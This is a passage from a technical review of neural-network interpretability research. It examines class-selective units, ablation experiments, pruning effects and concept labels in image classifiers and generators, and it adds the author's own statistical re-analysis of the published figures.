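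Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, got around both problems by changing what training rewards. To the usual loss they added a term that contains the average selectivity of the network's units:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}, \qquad \mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_u$$

The first part is the ordinary loss, in which $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the network's probability for class $c$. In the second part, $SI_u$ is the selectivity index of unit $u$. Leavitt and Morcos average it over the $U_l$ units of each convolutional layer and then over the $L$ layers, so that wide layers do not dominate. With $\alpha = -1$, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, so training can reduce the loss by making units less selective. A positive $\alpha$ rewards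 selectivity instead, and a larger magnitude strengthens the effect in either direction. The method works because the index is a smooth enough function of the weights for training to calculate which adjustments lower it.

The results for ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, suggest that the network does not need its natural level of selectivity. The third column shows the average index converted to a ratio, as for AlexNet above.

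| $\alpha$ | Average selectivity | Response to favourite class, relative to the others, at that selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 2.1 times | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 1.6 times | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | 1.3 times | no significant change from 51.6% |

Accuracy suffered only once average selectivity fell below about 0.10. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of roughly two points. A network modelled on VGG-16 lost half a point when selectivity fell to a fifth of its usual level, and about one point when it fell to a tenth. By contrast, even the weakest reward for selectivity lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy, and a strong one reduced it to about 25%.

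A layer can have a low average selectivity and still contain a few highly selective units. In a layer of 512 units with an average selectivity of 0.12, 20 units could have the maximum index of 1 if the other 492 averaged 0.08. Bau and colleagues needed 20 units for a scene class, so moderate penalties do not rule out the arrangement they describe. The ResNet-20 result is harder to explain this way. A twentyfold cut from 0.22 leaves an average of about 0.01, which would allow only about one fully selective unit in every hundred, with no selectivity in the rest.

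Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether the signal for a class had been spread over several units, so that none of them was selective but a weighted sum of their outputs was. They searched each layer for the weighted sum with the highest selectivity. On average across the network, this maximum fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in combinations of units as well as in single units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum was nearly the same under every penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this was because these layers are close to the output layer. The output layer has one unit per class and must be selective, so they did not penalize it.

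This exception supports the sceptical case. Near the output, the network still had directions that picked out single classes, as any classifier must, but those directions no longer had to match single units. This suggests that a network can carry its class evidence in combinations of units with little or no loss of accuracy.

Leavitt and Morcos drew the strongest conclusion in their 2020 position paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, writing that the selectivity of single neurons "may be a red herring" for anyone trying to understand how networks function. A later review, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), also concludes from the penalty results that good performance does not require selectivity. It adds that selectivity can still be useful, because Leavitt and Morcos found in a follow-up study that more of it can protect a network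 against some adversarial attacks, while less of it helps with natural changes to the images.

### Selective units early in training

Ordinary training produces selective units, which is odd if networks can do without them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai, Morcos, Leavitt and colleagues, 2023) tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 networks as they trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). It then fell over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level in the early and middle parts of the network, but stayed high in the last of the four main blocks.

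The researchers then applied a very strong penalty, with $\alpha = -20$, to the first three blocks. Networks trained under it from the start did significantly worse than unpenalized ones, but those penalized only from the fifth epoch did almost as well. Starting the penalty at any point after the first epoch was also nearly harmless, so the first pass through the data was the sensitive period. When the penalty was present from the start and later removed, networks recovered slowly, over more than 20 epochs.

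Ranadive and colleagues call the selective units that remain in the early and middle blocks vestigial. They speculate that when training begins, a network's layers behave almost like one linear function, which makes class-selective units a quick and crude first solution for all of them. To support this, they show that the activity of early and late layers was much more alike at the start of training than afterwards. They say it is still unknown why selectivity early in training helps the network learn.

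The last block complicates the sceptical case. In a fully trained ResNet-50, removing the most selective units did less damage than removing random ones in the first three blocks, but more in the last. Ranadive and colleagues never penalized selectivity in that block because they expected layers so near the output to need class information. Their experiments therefore did not test whether a ResNet-50 can perform well without selective units in the block where ordinary training makes them most common.

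### Damage to single classes

Morcos and colleagues measured the damage to performance over all classes. In reply, Zhou and colleagues ranked the units of their AlexNet by class selectivity and compared the ranking with the damage to overall accuracy and to accuracy on the worst-affected class. More selective units tended to do less damage to overall accuracy, much as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the worst-affected class. The plots record a fall in accuracy as a negative number, so selectivity correlates positively with the change in overall accuracy and negatively with the change in the worst-affected class.

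Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put this second correlation at about −0.22 and called it relatively weak. Zhou and colleagues had described the same relationship as particularly strong. "Relatively weak" is the better description, because a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the rankings. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant.

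Selectivity is more useful for predicting which class a unit's removal will hurt most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make that prediction from a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 scene classes. They trained it on units from three AlexNets and tested it on units from two others with different random starting weights. It named the worst-affected class correctly for 38% of units, far above the 0.27% expected from picking classes at random, but it was wrong for the other 62%.

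Kanda and colleagues found that removing a unit lowers accuracy on the class it prefers and raises it on others, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' reply. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports similar evidence from a general-purpose audio model, where silencing class-specific neurons had a more targeted effect than silencing random ones. In a test on musical genres, recognition of country and pop improved.

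### Ranking within layers and across the network

Another reply is that the result can depend on whether neurons from different layers are ranked together. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images. They ranked the neurons by mutual information with the class and by their own selectivity measure, then removed them cumulatively, starting from either the top or the bottom of the ranking. When they ranked all the neurons of an MNIST network together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing neurons at random. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the most informative neurons generally did the most damage.

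Amjad and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each of several groups disappears or reverses in the pooled data. An invented network with two units in each of two layers shows how it arises:

| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Accuracy lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 0.1 | 6 points |
| B | First | 0.3 | 8 points |
| C | Second | 0.6 | 1 point |
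| D | Second | 0.8 | 3 points |

Within each layer, removing the more selective unit lowers accuracy more, but across the whole network the relationship reverses. Removing one of the two least selective units lowers accuracy by an average of 7 points, compared with 2 points for the two most selective, and the Spearman correlation between selectivity and accuracy loss is −0.6. The reversal occurs because the layers differ in both selectivity and importance. First-layer units detect general features that all later layers use, so they are unselective and removing them does more damage. Second-layer units are more selective, but other units can often compensate for their loss.

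Pooling may have contributed to the −0.428 on CIFAR-10, because units in that network's early layers were less selective and removing them did more damage. But Morcos and colleagues also analyzed each layer separately, and they found a negative relationship within the early layers and none within the later ones. Accounting for pooling therefore does not make selectivity a good guide to importance. Kanda and colleagues' −0.43 comes entirely from fc6, so it involves no pooling across layers. The reversal that Amjad and colleagues found is also clearer for mutual information than for selectivity, and the within-layer relationship was weak in networks that used batch normalization or a sigmoid activation, an older alternative to setting negative outputs to zero. Pooling may also have affected the −0.22 for single classes, since Zhou and colleagues plotted all the units of their AlexNet together.

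### What a network can do without and what it uses

The penalty experiments are the strongest part of the sceptical case. They show that a network can learn to classify images about as well with very little class selectivity in its units, but not that an ordinary trained network makes no use of the selective units it has. The AlexNet that lost 23 points on "youth hostel" without its bed unit was relying on that unit, even if different training could have produced an equally accurate network that had no such unit. But the damage in AlexNet and VGG-16 is not evidence that networks in general need such units.

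An experiment could connect the two lines of work by training a network under the penalty, choosing 20 units for each class as Bau and colleagues did, and removing them. If class accuracy held up, the penalty would have spread the evidence over more units. If it collapsed, accuracy on a class would depend on a few units that are not selective for it, and the selectivity index would be the wrong tool for finding them.

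Leavitt and Morcos propose a different test for existing networks. The experimenter would remove the single units most selective for a feature, such as curves, and separately remove the weighted combinations of units most selective for it. If removing the combinations did more damage on images with curves, the network would be relying more on information distributed across units than on single units. Zhou and colleagues' comparison with random directions does not settle this, because a random direction is unlikely to be selective for any feature.

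## What the accuracy figures measure

The claim that a class depends on a few units is based on accuracy for that class collapsing when the units are removed, while overall accuracy barely changes. Overall accuracy is measured on tens of thousands of photographs, but accuracy for the class is measured on only one or two hundred. Bau and colleagues also score the single class on a different scale. The published numbers are enough to check how strongly these results support the claim. The calculations below are not from the papers unless credited, and each requires some assumptions.

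### From balanced accuracy to recall

Let $R$ be the share of ski-resort photographs that the network labels "ski resort" (its recall, or class accuracy), and $F$ the share of all other photographs that it wrongly gives that label. Recovering recall from balanced accuracy $B$ requires a value for $F$:

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}(R + 1 - F), \qquad \text{so} \qquad R = 2B - 1 + F$$

If $F$ is negligible, recall equals the gaps already given for ski resorts: 63% in the intact network, 28% without the top four units and 7% without the top twenty.

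In the intact network, $F$ is almost certainly tiny. The network mislabels 46.7% of the 36,500 validation photographs, or about 17,000. If these errors were spread evenly over the 365 labels, 47 photographs would be wrongly labeled "ski resort", or 0.13% of those that show something else. Even ten times as many would raise the estimate of recall only from 63% to 64%. Removing 20 units barely changes overall accuracy, so the estimate of 7% recall after removal is about as reliable.

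The conversion also assumes that the test counts a photograph as classified "ski resort" when that is the network's top answer out of 365. Bau and colleagues call the test a "balanced two-way classification problem" but don't spell out the rule. They could instead have applied a tuned threshold to the ski-resort score alone, much as they applied a threshold to the airplane unit's output. That is unlikely, because the airplane unit alone reached 85.6%, and a whole network trained to recognize ski resorts should do better than 81.4% with a good threshold. Under the top-answer rule, a class of average difficulty would score about 77%, so 81.4% is unremarkable. The code and the network's weights are public, and rerunning the test would show which rule they used.

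The same conversion works for the average over all 365 classes. Because the classes are of equal size, mean recall in the intact network equals overall accuracy, which is 53.3%. When each class's own 20 units are removed, mean balanced accuracy is 53.0%, which corresponds to a recall of about 6%. The average class therefore loses about 47 points of recall, so the collapse is real and not limited to a few classes. The drop is larger in recall than in balanced accuracy.

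### Where the lost photographs are

Removing the 20 ski-resort units lowered overall accuracy, which is an average over 365 classes, by 0.7 percentage points. The test set has 100 photographs per class, or 36,500 in total, so the network classified about 256 fewer photographs correctly. Ski resorts account for only 56 of that drop, and the other 200 or so come from other classes.

The bed unit in AlexNet gives a different split, which is much less certain because Zhou and colleagues report overall accuracy to one decimal place and the fall is only 0.2 points. The ranges in the table cover the values consistent with this rounding.

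| | 20 ski-resort units, VGG-16 | 1 bed unit, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in overall accuracy | 0.7 points (0.6 to 0.8) | 0.2 points (0.1 to 0.3) |
| Class-points lost in total | 256 (219 to 292) | 73 (36.5 to 109.5) |
| Lost by the named classes | 56 (ski resort) | 38 (youth hostel 23, bedroom 15) |
| Left for all other classes | 200 (163 to 236) | 35 (−1.5 to 71.5) |
| Average for each other class | 0.5 points (0.4 to 0.6) | 0.1 points (0 to 0.2) |

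Rounding hardly affects the estimate for ski resorts, where the target class accounts for between 19% and 25% of the net loss. For the bed unit, youth hostels and bedrooms could account for anywhere from a third of the net loss to all of it, because the accuracies were reported with two too few decimal places to narrow the range.

The ski-resort result is highly selective in that ski resorts lost about 100 times as much accuracy as the average other class. But the other 364 classes together account for most of the net loss in correctly classified photographs. Some of those classes gain accuracy when the units are removed, so the gross loss outside ski resorts is at least 200 photographs and could be well above that.

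An average loss of half a point per class could mean that every other class loses one correct classification or none, which would be close to harmless. It could also mean that five classes lose 40 each while the rest stay the same. In that case, the 20 units would matter for a group of similar places, perhaps snowy or mountainous ones, and "one class destroyed" would be the wrong description. The main text of Bau and colleagues' paper does not name the other classes that lose accuracy. It refers readers to the supplement for examples of classes whose important units overlap, but these are not a list of losses. It gives overall accuracy only for the ski-resort ablation. For the other 364 classes, it reports the collapse in accuracy on the class itself but not the effect on the rest.

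For each example unit, Zhou and colleagues plot the accuracy drops of all the classes in order and identify the classes that suffer most. The places that the network recognizes less well without its bed unit include hotel rooms as well as bedrooms. Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), gives a similar example from VGG-16, in which removing a unit that responds to people in hats lowers accuracy on both "baseball field" and "construction site". A plausible explanation is that the network no longer detects baseball caps and hard hats. But Bau calls this kind of evidence circumstantial, because nobody can ask a classifier what it sees once a unit is gone.

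Zhou and colleagues report that, across whole layers, no single removal lowered overall accuracy by a full point. For the same reason, this is only a weak limit on how much accuracy individual classes could lose. A loss of just under one point in a 365-class network could come from seven classes losing 50 points each. In a 1,000-class network, it could come from nearly twenty.

### What the 20 remaining units can do

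Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) write in the code notes for *What is the Role of a Neuron?* that keeping only a class's 20 units can leave accuracy on that class "mostly intact". For ski resorts, the evidence is a balanced accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 81.4% in the full network. The assumption that made the conversion to recall safe does not hold here.

With 492 units gone, overall accuracy is 2.1%, so the network mislabels about 35,700 of the 36,500 photographs, and each of them receives some wrong label. The remaining units are the ones most useful for recognizing ski resorts, so "ski resort" may well be a common wrong answer. The published score fixes only the difference between recall and false alarms, at about 55 points:

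| Other photographs labeled "ski resort" | Ski resorts recognized | False alarms for every correct "ski resort" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 30 |
| 44.6% | 100% | 162 |

All three rows give a balanced accuracy of 77.7% and are compatible with an overall accuracy of 2.1%. If the intact network's errors are spread evenly, as assumed earlier, it would produce fewer false alarms than correct answers. A network in the second or third row would be useless for finding ski resorts in a collection of photographs.

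The result is still evidence of sufficiency. Because false alarms lower balanced accuracy, the 20 units must carry information that separates ski resorts from the average other scene. The small average loss over all 365 classes (3.6 points of balanced accuracy) is stronger evidence than the result for one class could be.

The average other scene is easy to distinguish from a ski resort, though. Suppose that four other classes also show snowy mountains, making up 400 of the 36,400 test photographs that are not of ski resorts, or 1.1%. If the reduced network classified all 400 as ski resorts, its balanced accuracy would fall by only about half a point. The intact network has to tell such places apart to reach its 63%, but a score of 77.7% does not show that the reduced network can.

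A comparison with other sets of 20 units would also help, but the main text gives none. If 20 units chosen at random, or the 20 best for "bedroom", scored 60% on ski resorts, the chosen set would look less special than if they scored 50%. The 2.1% is a partial substitute. Excluding ski resorts, it implies an average recall of just under 2% for the other classes, so the network does badly on most of them when it has only the ski-resort units. But this may mean only that the network now picks "ski resort" or one of a few other labels for nearly every image. Testing whether the 20 units still distinguish a kitchen from a forest would require training a new output layer on them.

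### How large a drop chance can produce

Zhou and colleagues' maximum class accuracy drop is the largest of hundreds of noisy per-class drops, so it can be large even without any systematic effect. How large depends on how often an ablation changes, more or less by chance, the network's answers on photographs it was barely getting right or wrong.

Suppose that removing a unit turns 2% of each class's photographs from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, at random and independently. The expected change in class accuracy is zero. In a class of $n$ photographs, its standard deviation is

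$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.02 + 0.02}{n}}$$

With 200 photographs per class, this standard deviation is 1.4 points. The largest of 365 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about three standard deviations above the mean, so the worst-hit class would lose about 4 points by chance alone. The table gives this loss for other class sizes and for a higher rate of accidental changes.

| Test set | Photographs per class | Largest chance drop, 2% each way | Largest chance drop, 5% each way |
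|---|---|---|---|
| Places, 365 classes | 200 | 4 points | 7 points |
| Places, 365 classes | 100 | 6 points | 9 points |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 50 | 9 points | 14 points |

The two Places rows cover the two published counts of validation photographs per class. With either count, the main examples are hard to explain by chance, because their losses of 15, 23 and 50 points are far larger than anything in the table for Places. More than half of the conv5 units in the Places network had a maximum drop of over 10 points. That is also hard to explain by chance, though 10 points is only slightly more than chance could produce if the classes had 100 photographs and accidental changes were common. In an ImageNet network, a maximum drop of 10 points would mean very little.

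The rates of 2% and 5% are guesses, since Zhou and colleagues do not report how many answers changed in each direction. Their comparison with random directions is a better guide to the real noise because it uses the same network and photographs. The noise also affects their predictions of which class a unit's removal hurts most, which were correct for 38% of units. When a unit's largest drop in accuracy is only 4 or 5 points, the worst-hit class depends partly on chance, so no predictor could identify it reliably.

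The greedy removals have a more serious problem, because Zhou and colleagues appear to have chosen the units and measured the damage on the same validation photographs. If none of the 256 units in AlexNet's conv5 mattered to the class, and removing each one caused independent accidental changes at the 2% rate, removing the most damaging one would still appear to lower accuracy by about 4 points. Repeating the choice five times could produce an apparent loss of up to 20 points, compared with the 28 that Zhou and colleagues report.

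That is close to a worst case. Many units probably change fewer answers than this, and different units often affect the same borderline photographs. But the control with random units doesn't address the problem, because nobody selected those units for the damage they did. The figures of 28 points for five units and over 40 for ten are best read as upper estimates. The general finding doesn't depend on them. Bau and colleagues chose their units using training photographs, and recall for the average class still fell to about 6% on new ones. But they removed 20 units from a different network, so their result doesn't show how far accuracy in AlexNet really falls after removing five.

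Chance also affects small differences in the ski-resort experiment. Recall fell by about 7 points when only the 20 units remained, if false alarms are ignored. On 100 photographs, that could be 7 losses and no gains, or 17 losses and 10 gains. In the second case, the standard deviation of the net change would be about 5 photographs, so a net loss of 7 would be only weak evidence of a real loss.

### Uneven losses in compressed networks

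Engineers who compress networks have found the same gap between average and class accuracy. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ResNet-50 networks from scratch on ImageNet at each level of pruning, and another 30 without pruning. They pruned by setting the smallest individual weights to zero, gradually during training so that the rest of the network could adapt. For every class, they subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class. They used Welch's t-test, which compares the means of two samples, to check whether pruning had changed this difference.

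| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

At 50% pruning, overall accuracy had fallen by less than a point, but the accuracy of 170 classes had shifted relative to the average class, some up and others down. The average loss was much larger than the average gain.

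The significance threshold was 5%, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass the test even if pruning affected every class equally. The 68 classes that passed at 30% pruning are therefore weak evidence of uneven effects, and so are the 58 that passed when the weights were stored at lower precision (16 bits) without pruning. The counts of 372 and 637 are too high to be due to chance.

Hooker and colleagues also looked at images for which the most common answer of the pruned networks differed from that of the unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, these made up about 10% of the ImageNet test images. Even unpruned networks got only 39.8% of a sample of them right. People who inspected such images judged that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, and that 59% showed several objects. A drop in class accuracy after ablation might therefore occur because the class has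 many borderline images, which almost any disturbance could affect, rather than because it has a special link to the removed units. The ablation studies partly rule out this explanation, since removing random units lowered accuracy on the same classes only slightly.

These pruning results show that a nearly unchanged average accuracy is poor evidence that a change was harmless. Zhou and colleagues criticized the earlier work on selectivity on the same point. The results do not show where the evidence for a class is located, because pruning removes different things than ablation does and allows the network to adapt.

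Later pruning studies routinely report accuracy by class. *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) tracks the accuracy of the worst class in VGG-16 as pruning proceeds, and uses the area under the resulting curve as a score. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) cites work that found uneven losses across many models, and a proof that pruning distorts recall even when the training data are balanced. In its own experiments on small networks that detect intrusions from tabular traffic data, most of the uneven damage came from one method of pruning layer by layer, and a different method avoided it. The image results differ in this respect because the standard method for pruning those networks leaves the first layer intact.

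*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) linked the damage to particular parts of DeiT-III, a vision transformer. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, Zhang searched for a "class circuit", a set of nodes that reproduces the network's decisions about the class when every other node is fixed at its average output. Zhang also removed 70% of the network's weights without retraining. Restoring some of those weights inside a class's own circuit undid most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number elsewhere. The damage could therefore be measured for each class and traced to a part of the network, although that part was large. The average circuit contained 15% of the network's 74,160 nodes.

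Zhang also gave an unpruned copy of the original network the same further training that pruned networks receive to recover their accuracy. That training alone changed measures of single neurons, learned features and attribution maps (which mark the pixels behind a decision) about as much as pruning did. Someone comparing only the original and pruned networks might have blamed pruning for changes that ordinary training also causes.

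### What a sound report of an ablation contains

The most useful addition to the ablation papers would be a table showing, for each class, how many test photographs the network labels correctly before and after the ablation, how many change from right to wrong, and how many from wrong to right. Readers could then calculate the exact overall accuracy and see which other classes lose accuracy. Papers that score one class against the rest also need to state the rule for accepting a photograph as a member of that class, and to report hits and false alarms separately.

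The experimenter should choose the units using one set of photographs and measure the damage on another. The control has to go through the same selection. If the experimenter searches 256 units for the most damaging one, the control should be the most damaging of 256 random directions rather than one direction drawn at random. When the experiment keeps a set of units instead of removing it, the experimenter should also report results for other sets of the same size, and test the class against its closest neighbours as well as against everything else.

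Finally, one trained network may have quirks that another lacks. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks per setting, which may be impractical for every class in an ablation study, but even three or four would show whether a class depends on about 20 units each time.

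## Whether a concept label identifies the units that matter

Bau and colleagues describe their network as recognizing a ski resort through detectors for snow, mountains, trees and houses. If that is right, we should be able to predict from the labels of a layer's units which ones the network needs to recognize ski resorts. In their classifier experiment, they instead chose units by how much removing them reduced accuracy on the class, and looked up the labels afterwards.

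### Damage first or label first

An experimenter can find the units that matter most to a class and count how many have a fitting label, or test every unit with a fitting label and count how many matter. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose that 12 units in a hypothetical layer have the label "snow", and that removing one of them lowers accuracy on ski resorts while removing any of the other 11 changes nothing. An experimenter who ranks units by damage finds a snow unit near the top, and the label seems to explain why it is there. An experimenter who removes the snow units one by one finds that the label fails to predict damage for 11 of the 12.

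The four units that matter most for classifying ski resorts have four different concept labels, so the drop in accuracy from removing all four reflects a mixture of concepts. It does not show that the class depends on the snow units as a group, and it gives no information about lower-ranked snow units.

Readers can also easily find reasons why labels fit a class once they know which units matter most to it. Houses and trees appear in many of the 365 scene classes, so those labels would fit many of them. The units most important to "bedroom" detect beds, sofas and people's heads, and a reader can think of a reason for the heads too. The labels come from IoU scores computed independently of the ablations, so the match is not circular, but it is weak evidence when the person judging it has already seen the ranking. A better check would be to ask people to match lists of labels to classes without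 seeing the ranking, and count their mistakes.

Some labels will also describe their units poorly, because a unit that responds to several unrelated things is named after only one of them.

### Concept scores and damage in the scene networks

For every unit in their AlexNet trained on Places, Zhou and colleagues measured the IoU with its best-matching concept and the drop in accuracy on the worst-affected class when the unit was removed. Removing units that matched a concept better tended to cause a larger drop, but this correlation was weaker than the one between class selectivity and the drop.

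Zhou and colleagues suggest that the relationship is weaker because units aligned with a concept spread their contribution over many classes. That is plausible for a concept such as trees, but it is hard to reconcile with another of their results. The better a unit matched a concept, the less its removal tended to reduce overall accuracy, whereas losing a contribution to many classes should reduce it more. This may be partly because the correlations combine units from different layers, and units in later layers both match concepts better and matter less to overall accuracy.

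Zhou and colleagues got a more favourable result for labels with a classifier they trained to predict which class a unit's removal hurts most. They tried class selectivity and two other kinds of information about the unit as input. The test covered 512 units, 256 from the last convolutional layer of each of two AlexNets, and the published percentages convert exactly into whole numbers of units.

| Information about each unit | Worst-affected class named correctly | Units out of 512 |
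|---|---|---|
| IoU with every concept | 38.67% | 198 |
| Correlation with each class's predicted probability | 38.28% | 196 |
| Selectivity for each class | 38.08% | 195 |
| Average of the three predictions | 39.06% | 200 |

Zhou and colleagues write that concept alignment outperforms the other two, but it beats selectivity by only three units. Combining all three kinds of information gains only two more units, so a unit's concept scores seem to carry much the same information as its responses to the classes.

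The classifier also had much more information than a label. It received a unit's IoU with each of about 1,200 concepts, so it could use a weak overlap with pillows or lamps as well as the best match with beds. It also learned from ablations of the three training networks which concepts go with damage to which classes. The result therefore shows that a full set of concept scores, combined with past ablation results, often identifies the class at risk. It doesn't measure how often the label "bed" alone would lead someone to predict "youth hostel".

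Zhou and colleagues give no baseline for these figures. Uniform guessing would be right 0.27% of the time, but that is too easy to beat if removing many different units hurts the same few fragile classes most. A better baseline would always predict the class that was most often the worst affected in the three training networks. Another would shuffle the concept scores among the units and retrain the classifier. Without one of these, it is hard to say how much of the 38.67% comes from the concepts.

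For each unit in VGG-16's conv5_3 layer, Bau and colleagues counted the classes for which it ranked among the four most important units. The 365 classes give 1,460 such rankings across 512 units, so the average unit was important to about three classes. Units important to more classes had higher IoU scores with concepts than units important to one class or none. A good label is therefore a sign that a unit is important to many classes. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' suggestion, and it makes labels less useful for finding the units on which a single class depends.

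Some of that pattern may come from the way IoU works, however. The method treats every unit as firing on 1% of positions. Suppose that some object appears in only one scene class and fills a tenth of every photograph of it. The object then covers 0.1/365, or 0.027%, of all positions in the validation set. Even a unit that fires on every one of those positions cannot have an IoU above

$$\frac{0.027\%}{1\%} = 0.027$$

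which is below the 4% that Bau and colleagues require of a detector. If the same object appeared in ten classes, the ceiling would be 0.27. A unit that detects something peculiar to one class can therefore look uninterpretable merely because its concept is rare. Scoring each unit on a set of images in which every concept is equally common would show how much of the pattern survives.

### Tree units in an image generator

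In the same paper, Bau and colleagues did start from the label, but in a network that makes images. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to turn a list of random numbers into a picture that resembles its training photographs. Theirs had learned from photographs of churches. They ranked the 512 units of one middle layer by their IoU with trees in the finished pictures, then set the top 20 to zero. Over 10,000 random pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. (The match with the classifier's 53.3% accuracy is a coincidence.)

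Other objects stayed in place, and where a tree had disappeared, the generator filled in the walls and windows behind it. The researchers also set the 20 units that best matched doors to high values at chosen positions. Doors appeared on buildings, most readily where there was already a window, but hardly ever in the sky or on a tree. The units' effect depended on what the rest of the network was generating at that spot.

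Here the label did identify units with the expected effect, though nearly half the tree pixels remained. One likely reason is that many other units also help draw trees. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) counted 65 units out of 512 that matched sofas in one layer of a living-room generator, so 20 units may not be all the units that match a concept. In the 2020 paper's kitchen generator, the response of a single window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the generator often drew large windows when that unit was inactive.

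*GAN Dissection* also contains a direct comparison of the two orders of selection. Besides ranking units by IoU, Bau and colleagues searched for the units with the largest effect on trees. They measured the effect of a set of units $U$ on a concept $c$ as

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

where $x_i$ is the picture with the units forced on, $x_a$ is the picture with them set to zero, and $s_c$ marks the pixels that a segmentation network recognizes as the concept. There are far too many possible sets to try, so they gave each unit a dial $\alpha_u$ between 0 (leave the unit alone) and 1 (force it fully). They then adjusted all the dials together to make the effect as large as possible, with a penalty that favoured small settings:

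$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\left(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2\right)$$

Removing the units to which the search gave the highest settings eliminated trees more effectively than removing the same number of units with the highest IoU. This confirms that the best-labeled units are not simply the most influential ones, although one would expect a search that maximizes an effect to beat a ranking that ignores it.

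The generator is an easier case for concept labels than a classifier. In the generator, the label and the outcome both concern trees, and the unit's activation is part of the computation that draws them. In a classifier, a snow unit responds to snow already in the photograph, but the outcome is the class "ski resort". Later layers may use that unit, use another unit that responds to snow, or rely on chairlifts. A test in a classifier therefore also has to cover the step from the concept to the class.

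### Silencing units that respond to faces or scenes

Neuroscientists locate the brain's face regions by comparing its responses to faces with its responses to other things. Some researchers use the same procedure to find units in artificial networks, then silence those units. This is a label-first test that selects units by a broad category, such as faces, instead of by a dissection label.

*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) gives reason to expect such groups of units to have separate functions. It found that networks trained on both face and object recognition developed separate systems for the two. Other visual categories separated to varying degrees. But a system can take up a large part of a network, so separation alone is not evidence that a category depends on a few units.

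*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports an experiment on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without class labels. The researchers showed the network 288 images each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, plus 144 scrambled images. A unit counted as face-selective only if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other kinds of image, after correction for multiple tests. The same rule applied to the other categories. The researchers then set all the units selective for one category to zero throughout the network and measured how often the correct class, out of 1,000 ImageNet classes, was among the network's five best guesses.

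Removing the face-selective units lowered accuracy on the ten worst-affected classes by 53.2 points on average, while removing the scene-selective units raised accuracy on the same classes by 2.4 points. The researchers picked the ten classes on one half of the validation photographs and measured the losses on the other half, which avoids the selection problem in Zhou and colleagues' greedy removals. Silencing random groups, with the same number of units in each layer, produced no meaningful differences between classes.

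These groups were large. In the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, which is about 1,460 units if the layer has AlexNet's usual 4,096. In the convolutional layers, the researchers also counted each position in a feature map as a separate unit. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a category label identifies units with a specific function, but it provides little evidence about whether 20 units are enough.

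ImageNet has no "face" class, so the researchers could not use the class names to identify which class should lose accuracy. Some of the classes that lost accuracy were surprising.

| Units chosen for their response to | ImageNet classes that lost the most accuracy |
|---|---|
| Faces | Several dog breeds, seat belt, cradle |
| Bodies | Animals, articles of clothing |
| Scenes | Certain places, large objects |
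| Written words | Insects, padlock, wallet, dust jacket |

The effect on seat belts and cradles makes sense, since people often appear in those photographs. Few people would have predicted from the label "word" that insects would be affected. The researchers suggest that ImageNet contains little text, and that things with thin lines, such as insects, may activate the same units.

The units' responses to a class predicted its loss of accuracy much better than their labels did. This link, already described for face units, held for all four groups. The average correlation was −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation between classes. Silencing only the most selective 1% of face units in each layer gave a correlation nearly as strong, at −0.54. This does not establish that silencing the 1% did as much harm as silencing the whole group, because the correlation reflects which classes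 lose the most accuracy, not how much they lose.

A network with a very different design showed an even cleaner separation. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) took a pretrained model that accepts images, sound and text, assigned its units to positions on a flat sheet, and trained it further so that neighbouring units would respond to similar things. Face-selective units ended up in a compact patch. Suppressing the top 10% of them cut face identification to nearly zero and left accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Suppressing units selective for those other categories barely affected faces. The localized face region had 339 units, so if the experiment used the same region, 10% would be about 34.

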